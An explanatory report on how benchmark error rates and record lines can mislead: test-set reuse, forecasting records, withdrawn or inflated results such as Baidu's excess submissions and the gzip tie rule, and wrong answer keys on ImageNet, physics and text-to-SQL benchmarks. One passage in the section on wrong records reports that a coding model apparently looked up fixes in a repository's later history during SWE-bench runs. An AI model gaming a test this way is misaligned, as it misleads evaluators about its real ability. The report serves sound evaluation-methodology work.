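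| System | Official 10,000 | Lost 50,000 | Increase in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFKR-a (three networks combined) | 0.24% | 0.32% | 33% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% | 43% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% | 24% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% | 32% |
| TFKR-b (one network) | 0.86% | 0.97% | 13% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% | 22% |
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% | 8% |

Every system made more mistakes on the lost digits, but the ranking barely changed. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 swapped places, as did LeNet-5 and TFKR-b, and the best system stayed first. Its error rose by 0.08 points, four times the gap between the last two MNIST records.

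Yadav and Bottou conclude that repeated use does make a test set less reliable, though far less than people had feared. Part of the increase may instead have occurred because the 10,000 official images happened to be slightly easy. All the systems share those images, so every official error rate would then be too low, even without repeated use.

Rankings hold up better than error levels because the systems are compared on the same images. In one example from the paper, two systems make 200 and 170 mistakes on 10,000 images. Only the first fails on 40 of the images, and only the second fails on 10. The conclusion that the second is better would hold even if this were one of 4,545 such comparisons. After only 50 experiments, however, the uncertainty in the first system's 2% error rate grows to half a percentage point in each direction, a range that includes the second system's 1.7%.

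Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set of 10,000 photographs for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They took images of a similar age from Flickr, the original source, and gave paid workers nearly the same instructions as for the original set. Top-1 accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. The accuracy of the best model on the original images fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, so its error rose from 17.1% to 27.8%.

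The order again held almost exactly. The former leader came third, in a near-tie, and AlexNet was 64th on both sets. A straight line describes the relationship well. In terms of error, it is

new error ≈ 9.2 points + 1.11 × original error

Each point of accuracy gained on the original images came with a gain of slightly more than a point on the new ones. If years of tuning had fitted the models to the original test images, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy on the new images, but they lost slightly less than the older ones. Recht and colleagues therefore consider repeated use of the original test set an unlikely cause of the drop, although they could not rule out a loss that affects all models equally.

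A more likely cause is that the new photographs were harder. The team made three versions of the new test set, which differed in how many workers had agreed that an image showed its class. The labels were correct in all three. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original images for the version closest to the original in worker agreement, 3.2 points lower for a stricter version, and 2.1 points higher for the images with the most agreement. A small change in how people chose the photographs moved the error rate by about 14 points, which is more than the record fell over many years.

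The new test set also makes progress look faster on a linear scale and slower on a logarithmic one. From AlexNet to the best model, error fell by 26.4 percentage points on the original images and 28.2 on the new ones. The proportional drop, which determines the slope on a logarithmic scale, was 61% on the original images and only 50% on the new ones.

Both studies cover image classifiers from 2019 or earlier, whose developers mostly knew what was in the training data. The studies don't show that rankings of language models are equally stable, because those models may have seen some of the test items during training.

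### Forecasting the next record

Erdil and Sevilla used best-so-far lines to predict how large the next improvement would be. Their 435 benchmarks had 1,552 improvements up to November 2021. With each improvement measured in log-odds, they fitted the model

ln(size of improvement t) = α + β × ln(t) + noise

Here t counts the improvements on a benchmark, α varies by benchmark, and β is the same for all benchmarks. They estimated β at −0.57, so the tenth improvement is typically about 27% as large as the first.

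To test the model, they left out the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks and predicted it from the earlier ones. The average error of the predictions was 10.6%, compared with 16.9% for always predicting no change. That baseline is easy to beat because every case they tested was an improvement, so "no change" was always wrong. The test shows that the model can estimate the size of the next record once there is one, but not that it can predict whether or when a record will come.

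They also concluded that the benchmarks were generally far from their limits, because β, at −0.57, was well above −1. If β is below −1, the improvements shrink so fast that their sum is finite, and the error levels off above zero. Otherwise, the sum grows without end and the error approaches zero.

This conclusion is much weaker than the estimate of β, partly because the series are short. They average 3.6 improvements per benchmark, with 13 at most, so the estimate mainly describes the early part of a benchmark's life. A single series reveals little. On MNIST, for example, the five improvements in log-odds are 0.34, 0.03, 0.11, 0.42 and 0.09, with the largest in fourth place.

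A rival model, in which each improvement is smaller than the last by a constant factor, fits the data almost as well, with an average prediction error of 10.8%. Erdil and Sevilla write that they cannot tell which model is right, but the two have opposite implications. Under the rival model, all the improvements add up to a finite total, so every benchmark has a limit above zero error.

A third problem is that the model counts records instead of years. If nobody sets a record on a benchmark for five years, those years add nothing to the data, not even an improvement of zero, so the benchmarks that have reached their limits are the hardest to notice.

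Some benchmarks were clearly near their limits before the data end. *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, a 2021 machine-learning textbook, notes that the best models classify all but a few pathological MNIST images correctly. Newer tests can also approach their limits quickly. By April 2026, the leader on Tau2-Bench's telecom tasks failed the equivalent of only 2 of the 114 tasks. Erdil and Sevilla expected most benchmarks to have a limit above zero and progress to slow near it. Their data support the narrower claim that, on average, improvements up to 2021 were not yet shrinking as one would expect near such a limit.

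According to the model's estimate of noise, improvements vary so much in size that one ten times as large as other recent ones should turn up about once in 50 records. A drop that large can be real, but it is rare enough to justify checking the original paper before adding the result to the line.

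## When a reported record turns out to be wrong

When a record looks suspicious, the best way to check it depends on what might have gone wrong.

| Cause | What happens | How people usually find it |
|---|---|---|
| Broken competition rules | A team tests more often, or with more data, than the rules allow | The organisers study their server's log |
| Scoring bug | The program that counts correct answers counts too many | Someone reads the code or writes a new version |
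| Answers within reach | The system can look up the solution during the test | Someone reads the records of the runs |
| Undisclosed settings | The score depends on extra computing power, tools or attempts that the announcement leaves out | An outside evaluator gets a different score |
| Failed reproduction | Other teams follow the description and get a worse result | Someone repeats the experiment |
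| Compiler's mistake | A collector types a wrong digit or copies the wrong row | Someone compares the entry with its source |

Organisers have server logs only when they run the test themselves. Teams can run SWE-bench Verified's public tests on their own computers, so the organisers cannot count how many attempts a team made before the one it published.

Models can also find the answers to some SWE-bench Verified tasks. Each task starts from a project's code as it was before somebody fixed a bug. If the copy includes the project's later history, it also contains the fix, and a model that can run commands may find it. Epoch AI therefore deletes all history after the original bug report and blocks network access. Users examined run records published by the developers of IQuest-Coder-V1, a family of coding models from a Chinese hedge fund's research division, and concluded that the model had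 looked up fixes this way. Clauday's *IQuest-Coder-V1* gives a score of 76.2% from the later technical report, so any earlier score for this model needs checking against that one.

A failed reproduction is hard to interpret because the second team may have made the mistake. Anthropic and Vals AI got scores about six points apart for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same finance benchmark, and the gap alone does not show which score is more accurate. It makes sense to mark a record that another team could not reproduce as unconfirmed rather than false.

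### Baidu's Deep Image

Deep Image was an image recognition system from the Chinese search company Baidu. Wu, Yan and colleagues, in *Deep Image* (2015), called it a "brute force" approach. They built a supercomputer for it and trained a larger network than earlier teams had, using higher-resolution images and many altered copies of the training photographs.

The paper's top-5 error on ImageNet fell by almost a quarter in three months as the team revised the paper. In January 2015 it was 5.98%. Microsoft quoted 5.33% from Baidu when it announced its own result, probably taking the figure from the paper's second version, dated 9 February. A later version had 4.58%, which Eckersley and Nasser date to 10 April.

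ImageNet's rules allowed two submissions a week to its test server. On 19 May 2015, ImageNet announced that one group had used several accounts to get around the limit, but did not name it. On 2 June it named Baidu and gave the details. Between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, Baidu's team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions, more than 40 of them within five days in March. The limit for that period of about 24 weeks was about 48 submissions.

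The organisers described two ways extra submissions help a team. It can submit many slightly different systems and report whichever scores best, or it can use the test scores to decide what to build next, when it should use only the training and validation images.

The gain from picking the best score can be estimated. With 100,000 test images, an error rate of 4.6% has a standard error of 0.066 percentage points. If 200 equally good submissions had independent sampling errors, the lowest measured error rate would be about 0.18 points (2.75 standard errors) below the true rate. With the 48 submissions that the rules allowed, the gap would be about 0.15 points. Similar systems tend to fail on the same images, so the real gain was probably smaller than either figure. Deep Image led its best rival by 0.24 points, which is more than this kind of luck would normally produce.

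The estimate doesn't cover the other advantage, using test scores to guide development, which no simple formula can measure. Under the rules, the system might have scored close to 4.58%, or clearly worse. The organisers said only that the results might not be directly comparable with those of other teams.

The ImageNet organisers asked Baidu not to submit anything to the server or the competition for 12 months. This included object detection and localisation, because those tasks share some images with classification. The team apologised for what it called a mistake and added a note to the paper. VentureBeat's *Baidu apologizes for exceeding submission limit for ImageNet challenge* reproduces the note.

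Baidu then investigated. According to South China Morning Post's *Baidu fires scientist responsible for breaching rules in high-profile supercomputer AI test*, the company concluded that a team leader had told junior engineers to exceed the limit, and dismissed the leader. AIwire (2015) identified the person as Ren Wu, the paper's first author, who denied breaking any rules and called the allegation of cheating baseless. The authors eventually withdrew *Deep Image*; the reason given in the public record is "a mistake related to ImageNet server submission".

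### ImageNet with and without Deep Image

Two other teams set records while Deep Image was circulating. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported 4.94% for a Microsoft system, and *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) reported 4.82% for a Google system. Both scores came from the official test server.

| Date | Result | Error | Line with Deep Image | Line without it |
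|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.66% | 6.66% | 6.66% |
| Jan 2015 | Deep Image, first version | 5.98% | 5.98% | 6.66% |
| Feb 2015 | Microsoft | 4.94% | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| Feb 2015 | Google | 4.82% | 4.82% | 4.82% |
| Apr 2015 | Deep Image, later version | 4.58% | 4.58% | 4.82% |
| Dec 2015 | Microsoft (MSRA) | 3.57% | 3.57% | 3.57% |

The table omits Baidu's 5.33% because it is unclear whether that figure appeared before Microsoft's 4.94%.

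Without Deep Image, Google's 4.82% is the record until 10 December 2015, when the organisers announced that year's competition results (ImageNet, 2015). The December drop in error is then 26% instead of 22%. In either case, Microsoft's result is the first below the human error rate of 5.1%.

The EFF notebook is harder to repair because its ImageNet table has neither of the February results. Eckersley and Nasser kept the 4.58% in the table and put "withdrawn" in place of the system's name. The rows on either side are VGG's 7.405% from August 2014 and Microsoft's 3.567% from December 2015.

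Deleting the withdrawn row therefore leaves the line at 7.405% for almost 16 months. In the summer of 2015, this puts the line 2.6 points above Google's 4.82%, while keeping the withdrawn row puts it only 0.24 points below. Anyone who removes a false record also needs to search for the results that should replace it.

Deletion alone is enough only if the curve is meant to show just the winners of the yearly competition, since neither Deep Image nor the February results would then belong on it. The other rows of the EFF table come from the competitions, so deleting Deep Image would be a reasonable repair, as long as the label states that the curve includes only competition winners.

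### How one false point hides later results

As the earlier example of VGG's misplaced decimal point showed, a result that is too low hides the honest records after it until something beats it. Here is an invented series with one result a year, in which the second should have been 19% but entered the table as 9%:

| Year | Error in the table | Correct error | Line as drawn | Correct line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
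| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 9% | 19% | 9% | 19% |
| 3 | 15% | 15% | 9% | 15% |
| 4 | 12% | 12% | 9% | 12% |
| 5 | 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% |

The results of years 3 and 4 were real records, but neither lowers the line as drawn. The correct line falls by 5%, 21%, 20% and 33% in successive years. The line as drawn falls by 55% in year 2, stays flat for two years and then falls by 11%. The wrong record makes steady, accelerating progress look like one breakthrough followed by stagnation. The endpoints are correct, so the average rate of decline over the whole series is unaffected, but an average that starts in year 2 is far too low.

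How long the damage lasts depends on the size of the mistake and the pace of progress. If the best honest error falls by a constant share r each year, a false record hides later results for about

years hidden = ln(honest error ÷ false error) ÷ ln(1 ÷ (1 − r))

where the honest error is the best one at the time of the false record. With error falling by 30% a year, a false record at half the honest error lasts about two years. A misplaced decimal point, which makes the error ten times too small, lasts about six and a half years. The formula does not apply once progress stops, and then the false record may stay forever.

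Deep Image caused little harm of this kind because its 4.58% was only 5% below Google's result and no result after April in the table above falls between the two.

Correcting a false record can still leave valid results missing from the table. Many collectors look only for records, so if the table already lists an error rate of 9%, they will skip a valid result of 15%. When the 9% turns out to be false, someone has to go back through the papers from the affected years to find the 15%.

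### A text classifier with lucky guesses

A scoring rule can also create false records on several benchmarks at once. *"Low-Resource" Text Classification* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, July 2023) presented a way to sort texts by topic with gzip, a file-compression program. Two texts on the same topic share words and phrases, so they compress better together than two unrelated texts do. To classify a new text, the method finds the two training texts that are closest by this measure and uses their labels. The paper reported that the method outperformed BERT, a language model from Google, on five datasets unlike the text BERT had learned from, including four in languages with little training data.

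When the two closest texts had different labels, the paper's program counted the answer as correct if either label was right. A real classifier would have to choose one of the labels without knowing the right answer.

Opitz (2023), in *Gzip versus bag-of-words for text classification*, recalculated the scores in two ways. One breaks ties at random, so a tie that includes the right label counts as half a correct answer:

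expected accuracy = (accuracy if every such tie is right + accuracy if every such tie is wrong) ÷ 2

The other uses only the single closest text, so there are no ties. Converted to error rates, the results are:

| Dataset | gzip, ties always right | gzip, random ties | gzip, closest text only | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda news | 10.9% | 17.2% | 16.5% | 16.2% |
| Kirundi news | 9.5% | 19.3% | 14.2% | 12.1% |
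| Swahili news | 7.3% | 15.8% | 15.0% | 10.3% |
| Average of seven datasets | 18.0% | 27.0% | 24.6% | 11.9% |

When ties always count as correct, gzip beats BERT on all three news datasets. Under either fair rule, it loses to BERT on all three, though only narrowly on Kinyarwanda. On Kirundi, breaking ties at random lowers gzip's accuracy from 90.5% to 80.7%, which about doubles its error from 9.5% to 19.3%. By the formula, about 20% of the test texts (2 × 9.8) must have had ties that included the right label.

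An independent program, *Reimplentation of npc_gzip of gzip + knn*, gives scores for 12 datasets. Counting either of two labels as correct raised accuracy on all of them by 0.1 to 13.7 points compared with using the closest text alone.

The smallest gain was on a Filipino dataset, where Opitz found that the test and training texts appeared to be identical, presumably because of a fault in loading the data. The closest training text was then usually the test text itself, with its correct label, which explains the accuracy of 99.9% with one neighbour. With two neighbours and ties broken at random, accuracy fell to 85.1%, because the second neighbour was a different text and could force a tie. These scores don't measure how well the method handles new texts, so Opitz left the dataset out of the average.

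In *gzip+kNN*, one of the original authors, writing as bazingagin, denied that the tie rule was a bug. The paper's appendix had explained the rule, and the score was meant as an upper limit on what the method could achieve. Breaking ties at random gives unstable scores, and repeating each of 85 small-sample experiments five times would have meant 425 runs. But bazingagin agreed that it was unfair to compare only this upper limit with other methods' ordinary scores. With ties broken at random and full training data, gzip had the highest accuracy on only one of the five datasets, SogouNews.

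Whether one calls it a bug or a choice, the original figure does not belong on a best-so-far line, because it is not the error rate of any program that someone could use on unlabelled text. The disclosure in an appendix was honest, but a collector who copied only the main table would have missed it.

### Two scores for o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a reasoning model called o3. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, as saying that o3 could solve over 25% of FrontierMath problems, while every other available system solved less than 2%. Those figures correspond to error rates below 75% for o3 and above 98% for the other systems.

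Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, tested the public version of o3 after its release and got a score of around 10%, or about 90% error. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, dates this result to 18 April 2025.

At least three conditions may have differed:

- **Computing power.** Chen had said that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model used a great deal of computation while working on each problem. OpenAI had also published a lower score in December, according to BusinessGhana.
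- **The model.** Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised* cites Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's staff, who said that the company had optimised the released version for speed and everyday use, compared with the one it showed in December.
- **The problems.** Epoch AI used an updated set of 290 problems and suggested that OpenAI might have used an earlier set of 180.

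Chance is not a plausible explanation for the 15-point gap. The standard error is 3.2 points for a score of 25% on 180 problems and 1.8 points for a score of 10% on 290 problems. The gap is about four times the combined standard error of 3.7 points. The two sets may also have differed in difficulty, which this calculation doesn't account for.

The 25% appears to be a real score for a version of o3 that the public could not use, with more computation than most users would pay for. The fault was that OpenAI had published so little about the settings that Epoch AI could only suggest reasons for the gap. An outside test was especially valuable because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

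Both figures can appear on a graph, but on separate lines. A line for the lowest error anyone had reported drops to "below 75%" in December 2024, with a note about the settings. A line for public models under Epoch AI's conditions has o3 at 90% in April 2025. Merging them would cause the same masking as a false record: a public model with an error of 80% would be a clear improvement on the released o3, but the merged line would not move. (Neither score is comparable with results on the corrected edition of FrontierMath that Epoch AI issued later.)

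### What to do with the entry

Before changing an entry, it helps to ask whether a run really produced the score, and under what conditions.

| Entry | Where the figure came from | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Image, 4.58% | A real test score after far too many submissions | Exclude from the line and record why |
| gzip on Kirundi news, 9.5% | A scoring rule that used the answer key | Replace with 19.3% or 14.2%, naming the rule |
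| o3 on FrontierMath, below 75% | A real run with an unreleased version | Keep, with the conditions, on its own line |
| VGG as the 2014 ImageNet winner, 7.405% | A real score for the wrong entry | Replace with GoogLeNet's 6.66% |

There are four common ways to correct a collection, and they differ in how they affect people who have already copied the number.

**Deleting** the entry immediately removes the false point from the chart. But someone who copied the entry earlier and comes back to check it will find nothing, and can't tell whether it was removed on purpose or is missing by accident. A later volunteer may also find the old paper and add the result again.

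**Flagging** keeps the entry and attaches a warning, so anyone who returns to the source learns what happened. Software must be able to read the warning, too. In the EFF table, "withdrawn" appears in the column for the system's name while 0.0458 remains in the error column, so a program that looks for the lowest error will still count the withdrawn result. A separate yes-or-no column showing whether each result is valid would prevent this.

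**Replacing** the number works when a corrected one exists. The gzip classifier has two candidates, but Deep Image has none because nobody knows what the team would have scored with 48 submissions. If the old number disappears without a note, people who copied it may suspect their own work when their figures no longer match the source.

**Keeping dated versions** preserves the table as it was before and after a correction. The error rate plotted for a given date then depends on which version is used. For 1 May 2015, a version from that month gives 4.58%, and a corrected version gives 4.82%. A historian of the field may want the figure that people believed at the time, while a forecaster needs the corrected one. This method takes the most work, but a study that names the version it used remains reproducible after the correction.

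None of the four corrects copies of the figure in other papers. In December 2015, six months after the organisers named Baidu, the survey *Deep Learning Algorithms with Applications to Video Analytics for A Smart City* (2015) still presented Deep Image's 5.98% as a recent achievement. That figure was the oldest of Baidu's three, and two honest teams had beaten it in February.

A wrong result can also distort comparisons in the papers that copy it. "Delving Deep into Rectifiers" reports Microsoft's 4.94% as an improvement of about 17% on the latest result, the 5.98% from Baidu's Deep Image. Without Deep Image, the comparison is with GoogLeNet, and the improvement is about 26%. The paper lists the 5.98% among results on the test images, while "Batch Normalization" puts it in a table of results on the validation images. Both teams wrote before the organisers had noticed the breach, so more careful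 checking by either team would not have revealed it.

For most collections, a practical compromise is to keep the false entry, mark it as invalid with a date and a reason, and add any corrected figure as a new row. The maintainer can then recalculate the lowest error rate over time and search for results that were overlooked because they didn't beat the false record.

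## When the test set's own answers are wrong

When an answer key is wrong, a correct answer counts as an error, and a wrong answer that matches the key does not. Faults in the key affect every point on a curve, whereas a false record affects only one. The faults matter most when error rates are low, because systems then make few real mistakes.

### What wrong keys do to an error rate

Let w be the share of items with a wrong key and e the system's error rate on items with a correct key. Let q be the chance that the system's answer to an item with a wrong key matches that key. The recorded errors then consist of real mistakes on items with a correct key and mismatches with wrong keys.

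observed error = (1 − w)e + w(1 − q)

For a perfect system, e and q are both zero, so its observed error is w. A system can have an observed error below w only by matching some of the key's wrong answers.

Suppose a test has 1,000 items and 60 of the keys are wrong, so w is 6%:

| System | Mistakes on 940 sound items | Wrong keys matched, out of 60 | Recorded errors | Observed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
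| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 0 + 60 = 60 | 6.0% |
| A | 20 | 6 | 20 + 54 = 74 | 7.4% |
| B | 30 | 24 | 30 + 36 = 66 | 6.6% |
| C | 10 | 24 | 10 + 36 = 46 | 4.6% |

B makes more mistakes than A on the items with correct keys but still ranks above it. C appears to beat a perfect system, which would have 60 recorded errors because 60 keys are wrong. C has 46, so it must have reproduced at least 14 of the wrong answers.

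In general, B overtakes a better system A when

w(q_B − q_A) > (1 − w)(e_B − e_A)

If 6% of a test's answer keys are wrong, a system that matches 10 percentage points more of those wrong keys than another system can score at least as well with a true error rate up to 0.64 points higher. That rarely matters when a benchmark is new and systems are many points apart, but the leaders on an old benchmark are often separated by only a few tenths of a point.

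Wrong keys also make steady progress look like a slowdown. If q is zero and the true error halves from 10% to 5%, the observed error falls by 31%, from 15.4% to 10.7%. When the true error later halves from 2% to 1%, the observed error falls by only 12%, from 7.9% to 6.9%.

A system can match a wrong answer key in several ways. If the question is yes-or-no, any wrong answer matches the key. A system trained on data labelled by the same annotators may have learned their labelling habits, and one that saw the test during training may have memorised the key.

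### Finding wrong keys with classifiers

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined the test sets of ten widely used datasets. They estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average, and at least 6% of those on ImageNet's validation images. They found candidates with a method called confident learning:

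1. Train a classifier on part of the data and let it predict the rest, rotating the parts until every item has a prediction from a classifier that never saw its label.
2. For each class, average the probability that the classifier gives to that class over all items with that label. This average is the class's threshold, and it allows for the classifier being more confident about some classes than others.
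3. Flag an item if another class passes its own threshold. If photographs labelled "apple" get an average probability of 70% for apple, a photograph labelled "strawberry" that gets 85% for apple is suspicious.
4. Ask people to look at the flagged items.

The human check is essential, because the checkers confirmed errors in only 51% of the flagged items. They did not check the unflagged items, so the estimates are lower limits.

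A simpler method is to look at the items that strong models get wrong. Makers of hard benchmarks keep the items that current models fail, on the assumption that they are difficult. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured how many of these items just have a wrong label. ImageNet's 50,000 validation images suit this purpose because two separate teams have relabelled them. The table uses the newer relabelling, ReImageNet, and leaves out images whose annotation was uncertain. The last column is calculated from the others.

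| Screen | Images left | Mislabelled | Share of all mislabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48,912 | 11.1% | 100% |
| One ResNet-50 classifier fails | 11,518 | 27.6% | 59% |
| All 66 classifiers fail | 1,833 | 61% | 21% |

Most of the images that the strictest screen flags for review have wrong labels, but the screen misses four-fifths of all the wrong labels, because a single classifier that reproduces a wrong label is enough to take the image off the list. Each time the number of images left on the list halved, the share with wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.4.

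The middle row also gives a real value for q. ResNet-50 failed to match the label on 59% of the mislabelled images and matched the wrong label on the other 41%. Its error on correctly labelled images was 19.2%. The mislabelled images contribute 6.5 points to its observed error of 23.5%, and the correctly labelled images contribute 17.0.

ImageNet's competition series ends at a top-5 error of 2.25%, far below the 11.1% of validation images that are mislabelled. This is possible because a model's five guesses can include both the true class and the similar one that the annotator chose. If the hidden test images were mislabelled at the same rate, the 2017 winner must have included the wrong label among its five guesses for at least 80% of the mislabelled images.

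The share of wrong labels is uncertain. The older relabelling, ReaL, puts it at 15.7%, and the two relabellings agree on whether a label is right for only 86% of the images.

Guo also audited ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of 10,980 images that the image model CLIP had failed to classify even after zooming in on 324 different crops. Its makers had removed 2,280 images with debatable labels and estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were wrong. About half of the images come from ImageNet. Guo could check 5,464 of these against ReImageNet, and for 32% of those checked, none of the answers the benchmark accepts was correct.

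Across all of ImageNet-Hard, 42% to 48% of the errors made by the five most accurate of 103 models were on images flagged as mislabelled. ReImageNet's human annotators supplied the flags for most of the half that comes from ImageNet. Images from other sources, such as sketches, were flagged when two AI judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, both rejected the label. On a sample of those other images, a volunteer who hadn't seen the judges' verdicts agreed with 84% of their flags, and the judges found 65% of the labels that the volunteer considered wrong. On another benchmark, ImageNet-A, the judges found only 1 of 14 wrong labels. Therefore, 42% to 48% is a reasonable estimate for ImageNet-Hard, but it doesn't apply to ImageNet or to image benchmarks in general.

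### Expert re-marking

Specialists can also work through the questions and the models' answers themselves. This is slow, but it can separate a wrong key from other faults. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists at Yale and elsewhere review questions from six physics benchmarks, each in their own subfield. The reviewers put every apparent mistake into one of three groups:

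| Fault | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark: wrong reference answer or defective question | 194 | 63% |
| Grader: right answer marked wrong | 95 | 31% |
| Model: real mistake | 19 | 6% |

One grader error came from PHYBench, a set of physics problems up to Olympiad level. The answer key gave the tension in a rope as (√6/18)P, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6). The two expressions are equal, but the benchmark's scoring program compared how they were written and gave no credit. Such an item counts towards w in the formula, because a correct answer adds to the error rate.

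The combined figures leave out grader errors for two of the six benchmarks, because nobody had published the original verdict on each question. The 63% and 31% are therefore only a rough guide to how common each fault is.

### Why an audit of failures can only raise a score

To save work, auditors often check only the items on which a system was marked wrong. In the earlier 1,000-item example, suppose a system makes 47 mistakes on the 940 items with correct keys. It matches the wrong key on 12 of the other 60 items and gives the true answer on 48, so it has 47 + 48 = 95 recorded errors.

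| Score | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before any audit | 95 | 9.5% |
| After checking the 95 failures | 47 | 4.7% |
| After checking all 1,000 items | 59 | 5.9% |

Auditors who check only the system's failures find 48 wrong keys and turn 48 errors into correct answers. They never check the 12 items on which the system and the key share a wrong answer, because those were scored as correct. Every change therefore favours the system, however honest and expert the auditors are. Removing the 48 faulty items instead of correcting them has nearly the same effect, leaving 47 errors among 952 items, or 4.9%.

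Wrong keys also distort comparisons between models. Because nobody checked those 12 items, a rival model that gave the true answers is still marked wrong on all of them. To avoid this, auditors can also check a random sample of the passes. In this example, only 12 of the 905 passes have a wrong key, so a sample of 300 would contain about four of them.

On four of the six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. They found that the model had made a real mistake on 12 of these 250 questions. After the review, its measured error on UGPhysics, a set of undergraduate problems, fell from 17.0% to 7.9%. Part of that fall may come from reviewing only questions the model had failed. They note that the model often solved a problem correctly despite a wrong reference answer, but that doesn't address wrong reference answers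 among the questions it passed.

Their work on CMT-Benchmark, which tests condensed matter theory, is better evidence. They reviewed all 50 questions, repaired 29 and dropped one. With the same grader before and after these changes, GPT-5.6-Sol's error fell from 39.0% to 12.8%, so a large improvement remains even without the selection. Since 30 of the 50 questions had faults and the model's recorded error was only 39%, it must have matched the key on at least a third of the faulty ones. It probably filled in many missing assumptions the way the question's author had intended.

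Guo measured the bias directly by rescoring the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard in two ways. Lenient scoring accepts both the original label and the classes that the relabellers found, so, like an audit of failures, it can only raise a model's score. Strict scoring accepts only the classes that are really in the image.

| Scoring | Best model's accuracy before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 62.5% | 70.5% | 8.0 points |
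| Strict | 64.3% | 65.3% | 1.0 point |

The starting points differ because strict scoring leaves out images that contain no ImageNet class. Under strict scoring, the model gained credit for 26% of the answers originally marked wrong but lost it for 13% of those originally marked right, because the original label named something that wasn't in the picture. Most of the apparent eight-point gain disappears, and the remaining point could be due to chance (95% interval −0.2 to 2.2).

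### Sixteen database systems change places

In a text-to-SQL benchmark, a system receives a question in English and has to write a database query in SQL. The query counts as correct if it returns the same result as the answer key's query. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and two co-authors, 2026) examined BIRD, the text-to-SQL benchmark with the most systems on its leaderboard.

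An AI reviewer tested each answer key against the database, and people then checked every fault it reported. In a 498-question part of BIRD, the reviewer flagged 274 questions, and people confirmed faults in 228 of them. Further searching and an earlier audit by the company Arcwise brought the total to 263 questions, or 52.8%. One question was about grades 1 to 12, but the query in its answer key counted enrolment from kindergarten on.

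To measure how such faults affect a ranking, the team drew 100 questions at random from BIRD's public development set of 1,534 and corrected 48 of them. They then tested 16 systems on both the original and corrected versions. These were all the open-source systems whose results they could reproduce. On average, a system moved five places in the ranking.

| System | Place before | Place after |
|---|---|---|
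| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |
| GenaSQL | 6 | 1 (tied) |
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |

CHESS's accuracy rose from 62% to 81%, which halved its error rate from 38% to 19%. GSR's score rose slightly, but it fell nine places because others gained more.

Because the sample was random and the team reviewed all of it, corrections could raise or lower a system's score. For the average system, 16.4 answers changed from wrong to right and 8.0 from right to wrong, a net gain of 8.4 points. If the team had reviewed only the answers marked wrong, the gain would have looked about twice as large.

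The systems' exact ranks are less certain than the broad finding. With 100 questions, each answer is worth one percentage point, and sampling error alone can reorder systems with similar scores. The correlation between the rankings before and after correction was 0.32, where 1 means the same order. With 16 systems, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.7, so the old ranking may have been anywhere from useless to moderately informative. The ranking on the uncorrected sample did match the ranking on the full development set well, with a correlation of 0.85.

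### Wrong keys on a hidden test

BIRD's official ranking uses a separate test set whose answers are secret, so outsiders cannot audit it. In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) tried to infer the test set's quality from the development set.

The team first reviewed 200 random BIRD development questions by hand and found 68 wrong answer keys, or 34%. BIRD's maintainers issued an update in November 2025 that left 47 of the 68 unchanged. To cover the whole set, the team built SALUS, a program that has four language models write their own queries. It combines 44 simple checks, such as whether the results agree and whether a "how many" question leads to a count, and learns which model to trust on which kind of query. On the random sample, 81% of the keys it flagged were wrong, and it found 91% of the wrong keys.

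A detector like this both misses faults and raises false alarms, so the share it flags needs correcting:

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

On the updated set it flagged 37.2% of the questions. With a detection rate of 86% and a false alarm rate of 9% on that version, the estimated share of faulty questions is (37.2 − 9) ÷ (86 − 9), or about 37%, with an interval of 30% to 43%. The 47 unchanged errors make up only 23.5% of the sample, which suggests that some of the revised questions are still wrong or became wrong when they were revised.

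For the hidden test, Zhou and colleagues compared the order of the top 30 systems on the two sets using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The argument goes as follows:

1. If 37% of the development keys are wrong, small gaps between systems there are mostly noise. By the team's calculation, a gap below 5.09 points could be due to the keys alone.
2. A clean test set would confirm the order of such close pairs only about half the time, and τ should then be about 0.41.
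3. The actual value is 0.664, so the two sets agree more often than they should. The test set may contain the same kinds of faults, and systems that match the annotators' habits would do well on both.

The first step is the weak point because it assumes that every faulty key could move two systems in opposite directions, independently of the other keys. Similar systems usually gain or lose together, so the real noise is smaller and the expected τ is higher. The team gives this as a possible explanation, along with differences between the two sets. The comparison makes shared faults plausible but can't establish them.

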